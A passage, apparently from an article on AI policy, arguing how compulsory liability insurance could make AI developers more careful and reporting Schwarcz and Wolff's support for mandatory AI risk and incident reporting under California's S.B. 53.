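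For insurance to make developers more careful, the insurer would have to be able to refuse cover. A refusal would have little effect on a developer that could insure itself or move to a more lenient insurer. But if the law required cover and only one insurer sold it, a refusal could stop the developer's work. The insurer would then have much of the power of a licensing authority, and developers would have good reason to demand a right of appeal.

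Finally, someone would have to find out which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather start with compulsory reporting of AI risks and incidents than with stricter liability. They support California's S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. The law caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. That is too little to deter a large developer, but the reports could give insurers some of the data they need. Schwarcz and Wolff think the United States could have required such reports for cyberattacks twenty years earlier if regulators had not expected insurers to collect the data themselves.
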